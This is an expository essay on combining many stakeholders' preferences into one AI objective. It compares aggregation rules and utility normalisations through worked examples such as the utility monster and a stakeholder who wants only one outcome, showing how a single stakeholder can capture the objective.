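# Combining stakeholders' preferences in one AI objective: non-utilitarian rules and capture by a single stakeholder

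## What it means to combine preferences, and what capture is

Preference aggregation is the step in designing an AI system that combines the wishes or interests of many people into one objective. The stakeholders are the people or groups whose interests the designers intend the system to count. Suppose a system has to divide 100 units of a resource, such as hours of nursing care, among ten stakeholders who all start with nothing. Nine of them gain 1 unit of welfare from each unit of the resource. In one version of the example, the tenth gains 100 units of welfare from each unit of the resource, and in the other, only 0.01. How should the system divide the resource in each case?

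Equal division gives everyone 10 units. Each of the nine then has 10 units of welfare, while the tenth has 1,000 or 0.1, depending on the version. Both results are open to objection, but fully correcting either one leaves the other nine with little or nothing. In the first version, each unit given to one of the nine yields 1 unit of welfare, when it would have yielded 100 for the tenth. Maximising total welfare would therefore give the tenth all 100 units. In the second version, the tenth is far worse off than everyone else, which seems a reason to give that person more. Always helping whoever has the least welfare would give the tenth about 92 units and leave about 8 for the other nine to share.

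### Objectives and the rules behind them

An AI system's objective is the quantity its designers build or train it to maximise. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, defines an objective function as the mathematical specification of what a system should optimise or achieve. Designers of a system that serves one person have to specify what that person wants, but if it serves ten people who want different things, they also have to decide how much one person's loss counts against another's gain. An aggregation rule settles this by using the members' utilities to rank outcomes for the group. Social choice theory is the study of such rules. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that alignment becomes a social choice problem as soon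 as a system's decisions affect more than one person.

Designers cannot avoid having a rule by declining to pick one. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, point out that an agent's goals determine its actions, and that an observer can infer its goals from those actions. A system that divides the 100 units in any consistent way therefore behaves as if it had a rule. The designers also cannot hand the choice to the system. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, lists three decisions they must make first: whose views to include (standing), how to find out what those views are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation). A system could in principle deliberate about all three, but how it did so would depend on how its designers had set it up.

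Sometimes the rule is explicit. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, asked people to compare hypothetical results of a national policy for allocating donor hearts. The results differed in factors such as deaths on the waiting list, outcomes after transplant, geography and equity. An algorithm used roughly 40 comparisons per participant to estimate how much weight each person gave to each goal. The researchers then merged these individual weightings into one utility function, with total welfare as their aim, and used a second algorithm to search for the policy that scored best on it. The optimised policy reached 95% of the best score achievable with hindsight, compared with 66% for the current US policy. Both figures measure only how well a policy serves the merged function, so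 a participant with unusual priorities could find the merging unfair and the 95% irrelevant. The researchers note that future work could adapt other aggregation rules to the same procedure.

Most language models have no explicit rule of this kind. Developers usually train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge which of two answers is better and the model learns from the pooled judgments. Wojtowicz and colleagues write that this method largely sidesteps the question of how to combine preferences. Pooling still combines them, but nobody chose it for its effects on the people concerned.

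Researchers have to infer what such a model favours from its choices. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, on 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case ended in two medically defensible actions, and the model had to choose one by answering with a single letter. The researchers labelled each action with the ethical value it served but left the labels out of the text. When one of the two actions stood for justice, the models picked it 57% to 70% of the time. They leaned most towards justice as equal distribution, which in these cases meant asking whether a very expensive therapy deserved a disproportionate share of a limited budget. Justice as priority for the sickest came up less often. So these models, with no stated rule, tended to resist letting one patient absorb the budget,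 even where medical need was a reason to allow it.

The values that the models chose varied strongly with whether a committee, a medical team or an individual was making the decision in the story, so they shouldn't be read as evidence of a firm principle. Some of that variation may come from the way the cases were written, since nearly all the justice cases featured a committee. But *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), which compared models with people on matched allocation problems, also found that framing changes the models' judgments, and it observes that no specific fairness framework directly underlies them. Any hidden rule the models follow may therefore be unstable. *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) argues that designers who choose an aggregation procedure are making "a normative decision in its own right", and that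 learning from human feedback hides this decision but doesn't remove it.

### Utility: preference and welfare, level and gain

The rules compared below all work on utilities, numbers that rate an outcome for each stakeholder. A utility can measure either welfare, which is how well the stakeholder's own life goes, or preference, which is how strongly the stakeholder wants the outcome, for whatever reason. For example, if one of the nine would rather give her share of the nursing hours to a sick neighbour, doing so satisfies her preference but lowers her welfare.

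*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes self-regarding preferences, which concern one's own welfare, from all-things-considered preferences, which include moral and social concerns. It distinguishes both from elicited preferences, which are whatever answers a training method collects. In its example, a survey asks users whether they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Their answers are adequate evidence about their immediate welfare but poor evidence about whether the model should write such stories, because nobody asked about the law or the stories' authors. The participants in the heart-transplant study, by contrast, gave their views on what a good policy would achieve for patients, and few would have had a personal stake in it.

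The choice between the two meanings affects who can dominate an objective. If designers add up strengths of preference, they favour people with intense wishes, including wishes for others to do well or badly. If they add up welfare, they favour people who benefit a great deal, however mild their wishes. In the ten-stakeholder example, utility means welfare, and one unit of it is assumed to be worth the same to everyone. This is a substantial assumption, because a ranking of outcomes doesn't show how much better one outcome is than another, or how one person's improvement compares with someone else's.

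Even when welfare is the agreed measure, a rule for combining preferences can be based on stakeholders' levels or on their gains. A stakeholder's level is how well off that person is, and a stakeholder's gain is how much a given change would improve that level. People with lower levels tend to gain more, because a hungry person gets more out of a meal than a full one does, and helping the needy is then also the most productive use of the meal. The low-gaining tenth stakeholder is an exception, with the lowest level of all ten under equal division and also the smallest gain from another unit. Hospitals face the same conflict when the sickest patient is the one whom treatment helps least. Zhao and colleagues had to split "justice" into subtypes partly because giving priority to those in greatest need, which depends on levels, can require the opposite action from producing the greatest overall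 benefit, which depends on gains.

### Four rules

Under the sum rule, which economists also call utilitarian, the system chooses the outcome with the largest total utility. Under maximin, it chooses the outcome in which the worst-off stakeholder is as well off as possible. Leximin is maximin with a tie-break. If the worst-off stakeholders in two outcomes fare equally well, the system compares the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Under the Nash product, the system chooses the outcome with the largest product of stakeholders' utilities, each measured from a stated zero point.

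These rules can select different outcomes. Suppose three people could have utilities of either 2, 4 and 12 or 2, 7 and 7. The sum rule selects the first outcome, with a total of 18 against 16. Maximin leaves a tie, because the worst-off person has 2 either way. Leximin then compares the second-worst-off person and selects the second outcome, since 7 is more than 4. The Nash product also selects the second outcome, with a product of 98 against 96.

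The sum rule considers only the size of welfare gains, so an extra unit counts the same whoever receives it. Leximin gives priority to people with lower levels of welfare. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, contrast giving no priority to the worse off with giving them absolute priority, under which even a very small benefit to a worse-off person outranks very large benefits to better-off people. Nebel and Stefansson, in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, also place the two rules at opposite extremes. The Nash product lies between the sum rule and leximin.

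### Capture

Capture occurs when a rule's choice follows one stakeholder's interests and leaves the others far worse off than equal division would. Equal division has long been a benchmark in the mathematics of cake-cutting, where each of n people can demand a share worth at least one nth of the whole. *Fair mixing* (Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2017) applies the idea to group decisions. In its model, each of n people owns an equal share of the decision power, so they can guarantee an outcome they like at least one nth of the time.

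This matters because an AI system often has nothing to divide and may have to adopt a single policy or default setting for everybody. The benchmark is then an equal lottery, in which the system draws one of the ten stakeholders at random and does what that person likes best. Economists call this a random dictatorship, though each person has only a one in ten chance of deciding. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, if each person's utility is a weighted sum of a fixed set of features, a single model can match the average effect of such a lottery, either exactly or as closely as desired.

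Equal division is a baseline for comparison here, not an ideal. With the high-gaining tenth stakeholder, it produces only 1,090 of a possible 10,000 units of welfare, and plenty of people would depart from it for that reason. Many departures do little harm to the others. If the tenth received 19 units and the rest 9 each, the nine would lose 10% of the welfare they get from an equal share, and nobody would call that capture. Under the sum rule, however, their welfare falls from 10 to 0. Under maximin, with the low-gaining tenth, it falls from 10 to about 0.92. There is no exact point at which "worse off" becomes "far worse off", but the nine are clearly far worse off in both cases. Inequality alone is not capture. Equal division leaves the high-gaining tenth with a hundred times the welfare of anyone else, but the nine still get the full benefit of an equal share.

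The definition describes an outcome, which may or may not be unjust. Sakamoto (2025), in *A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings*, thinks that society should share the cost of a very expensive drug that greatly improves life for a few patients with an intractable disease, with a small loss for everyone. This is not capture when the cost is spread over a whole country, because no taxpayer ends up far worse off. Now suppose that ten people have only their own common budget, and that the drug for one of them uses up nearly all of it. The other nine lose almost everything the budget could have done for them, so the case meets the definition. Whether the group should buy the drug anyway depends on what it does for the patient and what the others give up, and reasonable people will differ. Someone who cares about equality above all may also think that maximin's division in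 favour of the low-gaining tenth stakeholder is the fairest available, because it leaves all ten with exactly the same welfare.

"Capture" covers phenomena that the literature discusses under separate names. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the best-known example under the sum rule, the utility monster, an imagined being who gets far more utility from each unit of a resource than anyone else. Fleurbaey and Tungodden (2010) describe two others in *The tyranny of non-aggregation versus the tyranny of aggregation in social choices*. In the tyranny of non-aggregation, a tiny gain for the worst-off justifies a substantial sacrifice by any number of better-off people, as happens with maximin and the low-gaining tenth. The tyranny of aggregation, in which a large enough total gain justifies a heavy sacrifice by the worst-off, fits more loosely, because in the standard case the total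 consists of tiny gains spread over many people, with no single winner. Capture under the sum rule is the special case where most of the total goes to one stakeholder.

### What capture does not cover

Outvoting a minority is nearly the opposite of capture by a single stakeholder. If the nine voted to share the 100 units among themselves, the tenth would get nothing, but no single stakeholder would have taken the resource. The harm can be just as serious. Aziz and colleagues note that a rule that selects the outcome with the most supporters ignores minorities entirely. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that if most of the people who label training data are insensitive to some form of discrimination, an AI system trained on their labels will almost certainly cause harm. It is useful to distinguish the two problems because their remedies conflict. Protecting a minority of one means giving that person's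 interests more influence than a head count would, but too much of this influence lets one stakeholder capture the rule.

Where the line falls also depends on who counts as one stakeholder, so any claim that someone has captured an objective assumes a particular list of stakeholders. Aziz and colleagues point out that leximin treats a group whose members agree on everything as it would a single person. If the nine were such a group and the designers entered them as one stakeholder, an equal lottery would give the tenth a one in two chance of deciding, up from one in ten.

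Deciding who goes on that list is a separate exercise of power. Baum calls the question of whose preferences count "standing". His example is a self-driving car that learns its driving style from the people inside it. They may like to go fast, while the people outside, who live with the pollution, have no say. The car's objective omits the outsiders, so the aggregation rule is not at fault. Korinek and Balwit would call the car directly aligned, since it does what its operator wants, but not socially aligned. Capture arises after standing is settled. All ten stakeholders are on the list with equal weight, yet one still ends up with nearly everything. Both problems would fall on LaCroix's "principals axis", a single dimension of misalignment that covers conflicts among the people a system affects. A designer has reason to separate them, because adding the outsiders to the list repairs the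 car's objective but does nothing about a utility monster who is already on it.

Capture also differs from an AI system's failure to pursue the objective it was given. Korinek and Balwit describe a developer who wants a CV-screening system free of racial bias and removes race from the training data. The system picks up on names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, so its decisions are still biased, which the developer did not want. By contrast, a system that follows the sum rule and gives all 100 units to the high-gaining tenth stakeholder does exactly what its objective requires. Better engineering would not help the other nine and could easily hurt them, since a less effective optimiser might have left them a few units by mistake.

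## Putting different people's utilities on one scale

In the ten-stakeholder example, one unit of welfare is worth the same to everyone. Designers who know only people's preferences have no such unit and must construct one, and their method can determine which stakeholder captures the objective. In this section, "utility" means strength of preference, not welfare.

### What preferences can show

Suppose a patient prefers 20 hours of nursing care a week to 10, and 10 to none. Her choices between gambles can show whether she finds 10 hours nearly as good as 20 or hardly better than none. If she finds 10 hours for certain exactly as good as a 70% chance of 20 hours and a 30% chance of none, then a scale that puts none at 0 and 20 hours at 1 must put 10 hours at 0.7. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, build a whole utility scale from such comparisons.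 The method works for anyone whose preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which are consistency conditions such as preferring A to C if one prefers A to B and B to C.

The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary. Utilities of 100, 107 and 110 describe the same patient equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperature. On every such scale the first ten hours matter to her more than twice as much as the second ten, so that is a fact about her preferences. But her choices don't link her scale to anyone else's. MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, point out that utility functions alone give no meaning to the claim that Alice's preference for coffee over tea is twice as strong as Bob's for beer over vodka. Preferences alone also can't show whether the tenth stakeholder gains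 100 times as much from each unit as the others do, or a hundredth as much. Multiplying all of the tenth stakeholder's utilities by the same positive number doesn't change their preferences, but under the sum rule it can turn an ordinary person into a utility monster.

People routinely compare one another's gains, but they use more evidence than choices between gambles. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk review several ways of measuring welfare directly, each of which needs its own assumption. One old proposal counts the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as the same amount of welfare for everyone. A more sensitive person then gains more welfare from the same rise in income, so the choice of measure favours that person before any rule adds up the gains. Another proposal measures welfare by hormone levels or the firing of neurons, which assumes that the same bodily change matters equally to everyone.

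### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that narrows down how a group's ranking can depend on its members' utilities. It has two premises:

- Each member's ranking of gambles satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and so does the group's.
- If one gamble is at least as good as another for every member, it is at least as good for the group, and if it is also better for some member, it is better for the group. Economists call this condition ex-ante Pareto.

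The group must therefore rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with every weight positive. So an AI system that handles risk consistently and never overrides a unanimous preference must act as if it were maximising such a sum.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's proof for two people uses a coin toss. Each person's scale runs from 0 for their worst outcome to 1 for their best. The group's scale runs from 0, where both get their worst, to 1, where both get their best. For any outcome that gives the first person utility a and the second person utility b, the proof compares two gambles. In one, heads produces this outcome and tails gives both people their worst. In the other, heads gives the first person a and the second person 0, while tails gives the first person 0 and the second person b. Each person faces the same odds in both gambles, so by the second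 premise the gambles are equally good for the group.

Let w be the group's value for the outcome in which the first person gets their best result and the second gets their worst, and let v be its value for the reverse. By definition, a utility of a is as good for the first person as a probability a of their best result, so giving the first person a and the second 0 is worth wa to the group. Giving the second person b and the first 0 is worth vb. The second gamble is therefore worth half of wa + vb. The first gamble is worth half as much as the original outcome, so the original outcome must be worth wa + vb.

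Someone who cares about equality may object to the coin toss because the proof treats the two gambles as equally good. In the first gamble, either both people get their worst outcome or neither does, while in the second, exactly one of them always does. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that some philosophers accept the second premise when outcomes are certain but reject it when they are risky.

Someone who accepts both premises still can't infer anything from them about the size of the weights. In the first version of the ten-stakeholder example, suppose each person's utility equals the welfare figure given and the nine each have a weight of 1. If the tenth's weight is above 0.01, the weighted sum is largest when the tenth gets all 100 units. If it is below 0.01, the sum is largest when the tenth gets nothing, and at exactly 0.01 every division gives the same sum. All three results are consistent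 with the theorem.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that a further principle would fix the weights. Under this principle, two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare, so everyone's utilities can come from the same function of welfare. To apply it, a designer must already know when two people have the same level of welfare. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought the theorem could help derive comparisons between people, but his method starts from a group ranking that people already judge to be fair, and the designer does not have such a ranking.

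The economist Amartya Sen objected instead that the theorem adds up utilities, which needn't be proportional to welfare. If utility were the square root of welfare, the sum would favour two people with 5 units of welfare each over one with 10 and one with none, although the total welfare is the same. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, defend a closer link between the theorem and utilitarianism. They assume that a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes already exists, and prove that anyone who meets Harsanyi's conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted version of the utilitarian sum. A designer would still have to find the weights.

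Doubling a person's weight has the same effect as doubling that person's utilities, so choosing the weights and choosing the scales are one task. A normalisation is a formula that does it for everyone at once. (Bargaining solutions reach their weights by another route, which depends on what each party would get if talks failed.)

### Scaling from worst to best

Range normalisation gives each person's worst outcome a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. Suppose an AI system must choose between policies X and Y. Ana's welfare is 50.1 under X and 50.0 under Y, while Ben's is 20 under X and 80 under Y. After rescaling, Ana scores X at 1 and Y at 0, and Ben does the reverse. The policies tie on total score, although Ben has 600 times as much at stake. If a second person is in exactly Ana's position, X wins by 2 to 1. Without rescaling, the sum rule would choose Y by 180 to 120.2, and maximin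 would also choose Y, because the worst-off person would have 50 instead of 20.

The result also depends on which options are included. If we add a third policy, Z, under which both Anas would have no welfare and Ben would have 50, the Anas score X at 1, Y at 0.998 and Z at 0, while Ben scores them at 0, 1 and 0.5. Y now wins with 2.996, against 2 for X and 0.5 for Z, so adding a policy that is nobody's first choice has reversed the choice between the other two. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, an online essay on such methods, no normalisation can avoid this dependence on irrelevant alternatives unless it makes one party a dictator.

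One response is to set each person's scale over all the decisions the system might face, instead of afresh for each decision. MacAskill and colleagues call the first approach broad and the second narrow. Under a broad scale, Ana's 0.1 would probably be a tiny fraction of her range and Ben's 60 a large part of his. MacAskill and colleagues also prove that any narrow method of this type can produce cycles, recommending A over B, B over C and then C over A. To use a broad scale, however, designers would need to know roughly where each option stands among everything that could ever come up.

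Normalising discards information about how much each person has at stake, but MacAskill and colleagues give three reasons why someone might do it. One could believe that everyone's best outcomes are equally good and everyone's worst outcomes equally bad. One could believe that there is no fact about how different people's utilities compare, and that a fair agreement needs some common scale. Or one could accept that some people's preferences really are stronger and still think it unfair for a utility monster to have so much influence.

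Range normalisation removes the utility monster's advantage in the ten-stakeholder example. The high-gaining tenth stakeholder's scale runs from 0 to 10,000 units of welfare, so after rescaling, each unit of the resource adds 0.01 to their score, the same as for everyone else. The sum rule then ranks all divisions of the 100 units equally. The low-gaining tenth stakeholder's scale runs from 0 to 1, and each unit again adds 0.01, so maximin gives everyone 10 units. Both forms of capture disappear because rescaling removes the differences in gain that caused them. Removing those differences is a mistake if they matter morally, as they seem to in Ben's case.

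Range normalisation also ignores everything between the two extremes. MacAskill and colleagues wrote mainly about a person unsure which moral theory is right, a problem they treat as formally similar to disagreement between people. In one case, Sophie has 99% confidence in a form of utilitarianism whose worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confidence in a theory that forbids all lying. A murderer comes to her door, and a lie would save her family. On a 0–1 scale, the lie is as bad for the second theory as the ten billion lives are for the first, so the theory she barely believes prevails. Among stakeholders, anyone who sorts every option into "acceptable" and "unacceptable" gets the same advantage, because that person has a full point at stake in nearly every decision, while someone with graded preferences has that much at stake only in extreme ones.

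### Scaling by spread

To correct this, MacAskill and colleagues favour variance normalisation, which rescales people's utilities so that each person's have the same variance (average squared distance from the mean) over all options. Dividing each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance, gives them a variance of 1.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that variance normalisation gives everyone an equal say. Someone who finds all options equally good does not affect which option has the highest total, however large their utilities are. They therefore measure a person's say by how far that person's utilities are from complete indifference. If this is measured as straight-line distance, it is proportional to the standard deviation, so equal variance means equal say. Some other measures of distance lead to range normalisation or to MADAM, which equalises the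 average distance from the median option. MacAskill and colleagues also ask how much a small increase in a person's weight would improve the expected result by that person's own standards, and only variance normalisation makes this equal for all. Counting only how often the extra weight changes the decision leads to another method, MD, which equalises the average difference between two randomly chosen options.

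Gustafsson argues in *Second Thoughts about My Favourite Theory* that variance normalisation can recommend a series of choices that is worse than the opposite series according to every theory involved. The equivalent for an AI system would be a series of decisions that left every stakeholder worse off.

Equal variance also allows a very uneven concentration of influence. Suppose there are m options, all counted equally, and one stakeholder gives utility 1 to a single option and 0 to the rest. That person's mean utility is 1/m. The variance is

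(1/m)(1 − 1/m)² + ((m − 1)/m)(1/m)² = (m − 1)/m²,

and the standard deviation is √(m − 1)/m. Dividing the original gap of 1 by this gives a rescaled gap of m/√(m − 1), which is about √m when m is large. For someone whose utilities are spread evenly from worst to best, the standard deviation is about 0.289 of the range, so the rescaled gap between best and worst is about 3.46 however many options there are.

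With 10,000 options, the one-option stakeholder's gap is 100. That is enough to outweigh 28 people with evenly spread utilities, even if they all agree on the best option and all regard the stakeholder's favourite as the worst. The other two methods favour the one-option stakeholder much more strongly, as the same calculation shows:

| Number of options | Opponents outweighed under variance | Under MD | Under MADAM |
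|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 17 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 28 | 1,667 | 2,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 288 | 166,667 | 250,000 |

Under range normalisation, the stakeholder who values only one option can at most tie with a single opponent. So range normalisation gives too much influence to people who rate every option as either best or worst, while variance normalisation gives too much to people who want one rare thing.

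### Cederborg's one-option stakeholder

Thomas Cederborg argues in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that a person who gives the maximum utility to one outcome and the minimum to everything else would take complete control of a powerful AI system built to maximise a variance-normalised sum of utilities. He assumes that the system knows perfectly what each of billions of people wants. In his example, one of them, Bob, wants only that one exact successor AI be created as soon as possible and given complete control.

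Ordinary people have many outcomes that are close to their best and many that are close to their worst. Someone who wants a world full of pleasant lives, for example, would be nearly as happy with many small variations on it. This keeps an ordinary person's rescaled gap small, while Bob's grows with the number of options. Cederborg concludes that Bob would get his preferred outcome even if billions of others considered it the worst possible, which would be a very clear case of capture.

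Cederborg's claim holds numerically if every distinct option counts equally. To outweigh 8 billion people with evenly spread utilities, Bob needs a gap of about 28 billion, which requires about 8 × 10²⁰ options. Cederborg's illustration includes successor AIs that give each person's delegate anywhere from 0 to 10²⁰ votes. Varying the votes of just two delegates produces about 10⁴⁰ designs.

Bob's power, however, depends on how the successor AI options are weighted. The method requires a measure, a set of weights for how much each option counts when the variance is calculated. MacAskill and colleagues propose using the decision-maker's prior credences, meaning how likely each option seemed before any evidence came in. If Bob's option has weight p, his rescaled gap is 1/√(p(1 − p)), so the number of options matters only if they all count equally. Suppose the designers sort all possible successor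 AIs into 1,000 broad types and weight the types equally. Bob's gap is then about 32, and he outweighs 9 people instead of 8 billion. Cederborg says that his conclusion about ordinary people holds "regardless of how one counts successor AI options". He may be right that they have many near-best and near-worst outcomes under any sensible count, but this limits only their gaps and not Bob's.

But designers who count options coarsely would have to justify their grouping, and people may care about differences within a group. A finer measure gives Bob more power. If there are infinitely many options and no single one has any weight, his variance is zero and the formula divides by zero. Other normalisations have similar problems. One compares each person's best result with that of a random policy, and *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, another online essay, notes that it is unclear whether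 such a policy would pick randomly among the system's outputs or among outcomes.

Ordinary fanatics, whose preferences are less extreme than Bob's, could also have some of his power. For example, someone who is satisfied only by a narrow set of outcomes, with a combined weight of one in 100 million, has a gap of 10,000 between their utility for those outcomes and for all others. That person outweighs more than 2,800 people with evenly spread utilities.

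Cederborg observes that the problem does not arise when one person weighs up moral theories, partly because that person is considering far fewer actions. The idea of equal say suggests a further explanation. It averages influence over all options, and most of the time Bob has almost none, because he doesn't care which of the other options wins. In everyday decisions his one option would rarely be available. A sufficiently powerful AI system could choose it at any time. (Cederborg also argues that some bargaining schemes reward people who want to harm others, which is a separate problem.)

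### The insatiable stakeholder

Some stakeholders may want far more than others. Suppose two people share 100 units of a resource. The first is fully satisfied by 1 unit, while the second's satisfaction rises evenly up to 100 units. On a 0–1 scale, the first unit is worth 1 point to the first person, and each unit is worth 0.01 to the second. The sum rule gives the first person 1 unit and the second 99. The Nash product, counted from zero satisfaction, gives the same split. Maximin makes the two equally satisfied by giving the first person about 0.99 units and the second about 99.01.

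The second person gets nearly everything under all three rules, but this is not capture, because the first person loses almost no satisfaction. An equal division would give the first person 50 units and a satisfaction of 1. Under the sum rule and the Nash product, the first person gets only one unit but still has a satisfaction of 1, and under maximin the figure is 0.99. This conclusion assumes that the first person really has no use for more. If they have merely learned to ask for little, they lose welfare that a scale based on preferences does not measure.

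The allocation can also depend on what 1 on the scale means. Suppose there are 100 units to divide, and the first person needs 50 to be fully satisfied while the second needs 1,000. If 1 means the best available outcome, the second person reaches it at 100 units, and maximin gives the first person 33 units and the second 67. If 1 means complete satisfaction, maximin gives the first person fewer than 5 units and the second more than 95, which leaves each about 10% satisfied. This is capture, because an equal division would have satisfied the first person completely, and the second person gets more only by wanting so much. The sum rule and the Nash product still give the first person 50 units.

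### Averaging real people's preferences

Zilberstein and colleagues had to choose a normalisation to combine the views of 26 members of academic communities on how the US should allocate donor hearts. They modelled each participant's utility as a weighted sum of six policy results, each scored from 0 to 1. Doubling all of a participant's weights would not change their answers, so the researchers could infer only the relative sizes of the weights. They treated each participant's weights as a vector, scaled it to length 1, and averaged the vectors.

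The researchers note that the weights could be scaled to add up to 1 instead, which can make a large difference. Suppose one participant cares only about years of life gained and another cares equally about all six results. If each person's weights add up to 1, years of life gets 58% of the total weight in the average. If each arrow has length 1, that share falls to 41%, because the weights in an arrow of length 1 add up to more than 1 when they are spread over several results. Scaling arrows to length 1, as the researchers do, therefore favours people with broad concerns over people with a single one.

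Neither scaling would let someone like Bob capture the objective. Each participant contributes only one of 26 arrows, and a weighted sum of six results cannot express a wish for one exact outcome. This protection comes from restricting which preferences people can express, which reduces accuracy. The fitted utilities predicted about 76% of participants' answers to ten further questions. Language models that also had participants' written explanations did no better, so the simple form may not have lost much accuracy.

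In the final average, years of life gained per donor heart had a weight of 0.37, survival on the waiting list 0.28, and the distance that hearts travel only 0.04. The weight on transplants for biologically disadvantaged patients, such as those with blood type O, averaged 0.10 but varied so widely that a few participants must have cared about it far more than the rest. In simulations, the policy optimised for these averages raised the years of life gained per heart from 4.5 under the current US policy to 10.1. It also increased the average distance hearts travelled from 610 miles to 731. A participant who cared mainly about short journeys would have been outweighed by the other participants combined, not by any one of them.

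## Adding utilities up, and the stakeholder who gains the most

Suppose again that utility means welfare, measured on one scale for everybody. The sum rule selects the division of a resource that maximises

W = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ),

where xᵢ is the amount that stakeholder i receives and uᵢ(xᵢ) is the welfare that i gets from it. Moving a unit from one person to another raises the total whenever the recipient gains more than the giver loses. A system that follows the rule keeps making such transfers until none are left. By then, either everyone who holds some of the resource would gain equally from a little more, or one person holds all of it.

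In the ten-stakeholder example, these transfers end with the high-gaining tenth holding all 100 units. The tenth would still receive everything if they gained just 1.01 per unit, for a total of 101 instead of the 100.1 that equal division produces. The other nine would lose all 90 of their units of welfare to raise the total by 0.9. Outnumbering the tenth would not protect them, because each transfer weighs the tenth's gain against only one other person's loss.

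### Diminishing returns

These extreme results depend partly on the assumption that the hundredth unit is worth as much to someone as the first. People usually gain less from each extra unit the more they already have. Suppose that welfare is proportional to the square root of the amount received, so that four times as much nursing care is only twice as good. Under the sum rule, the outcome then depends on how much more welfare the tenth gets than the others from the same amount of care:

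| Tenth's advantage | Units for the tenth | Units for each of the nine | Welfare the nine keep, compared with equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 31 | 7.7 | 88% |
| 10 times | 92 | 0.9 | 30% |
| 100 times | 99.9 | 0.01 | 3% |

Diminishing returns therefore make the sum rule fairly even-handed among people who differ moderately, but they give almost no protection against someone whose gains stay far above everyone else's.

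### Nozick's utility monster

Nozick's objection to utilitarianism, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), uses an extreme case of this kind. It has three premises:

- There could be a being that always gains far more from a resource than other people lose by giving it up.
- If there were, the sum rule would require everyone else to sacrifice everything to it.
- That would be unacceptable.

Nozick stipulates that the monster's gains stay large, so appealing to diminishing returns doesn't refute the first premise. The second premise then follows by arithmetic, as long as the monster doesn't need other people to produce what it consumes. Defenders of the sum rule have therefore questioned whether such a being is possible, or whether giving it the resources would be so bad.

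In *Negative Utility Monsters*, Chappell sets aside two complaints that have little to do with utility monsters: that morality can't demand so much of people, and that harming some to benefit others violates their rights. The remaining objection is that one individual's interests should not outweigh everyone else's combined. Of the three, this applies most directly to an AI system dividing a common budget, because none of the stakeholders owned the budget beforehand.

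Parfit (1986), in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, doubts that anyone can imagine the monster. If giving it all of humanity's resources produced the most happiness, its life would have to be millions of times as much worth living as other people's. Parfit argues that we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. But he doesn't think we can dismiss a case just because it could never happen in practice. Someone who believes that only preventing suffering matters, for example, has to accept that the painless destruction of all life would be the best outcome. Parfit thinks it would be no defence to add that nobody could bring this about.

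Parfit's doubt is strongest when the monster faces the whole of humanity, because it has to gain more than billions of people lose together. Against nine others, it only has to gain more than nine times their average loss. For example, a budget that would buy ten people some extra comfort could instead save one patient's life. An AI system with a short list of stakeholders could therefore face a utility monster even if none of them is superhuman.

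The monster has to gain a lot from the units but doesn't have to be well off. If the high-gaining tenth stakeholder started at −20,000, the sum rule would still give them all 100 units, even though this would only bring them up to −10,000 and leave them by far the worst off of the ten.

### A monster that starts in agony

Chappell builds a counterexample to Nozick on this point. Like Parfit, he finds it hard to imagine a life good enough to outweigh the ruin of everyone else's, and he doesn't think extending the utility monster's life would solve the problem. It would seem irrational to give up fifty more good years for an even chance of a hundred or instant death, which suggests that a hundred good years are worth less than twice as much as fifty. One possible reason is that people can complete their most important projects within a normal lifespan.

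Suffering, however, has no plausible upper limit. Chappell therefore imagines a being that can't be killed and suffers immensely at every moment. A large amount of unowned resources becomes available, and any resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. Chappell thinks it very plausible that the being should get all of them, even though one individual's interests would then outweigh everyone else's.

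In a harder version, other people already hold the resources and will die without them. Chappell makes these people the last generation, so that no descendants are at stake. He finds the utilitarian verdict less obvious here but still defensible, since our reluctance to accept it may be a bias in favour of whoever happens to hold the resources.

Chappell offers two explanations for why Nozick's original case seems so different. People may be picturing a creature whose happiness has a modest limit. If so, they are right that feeding everyone to it would be terrible, and the sum rule implies the same. Or they may be expressing the prioritarian intuition that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Chappell thinks utilitarians can be comfortable with either explanation, because they already have answers to prioritarianism.

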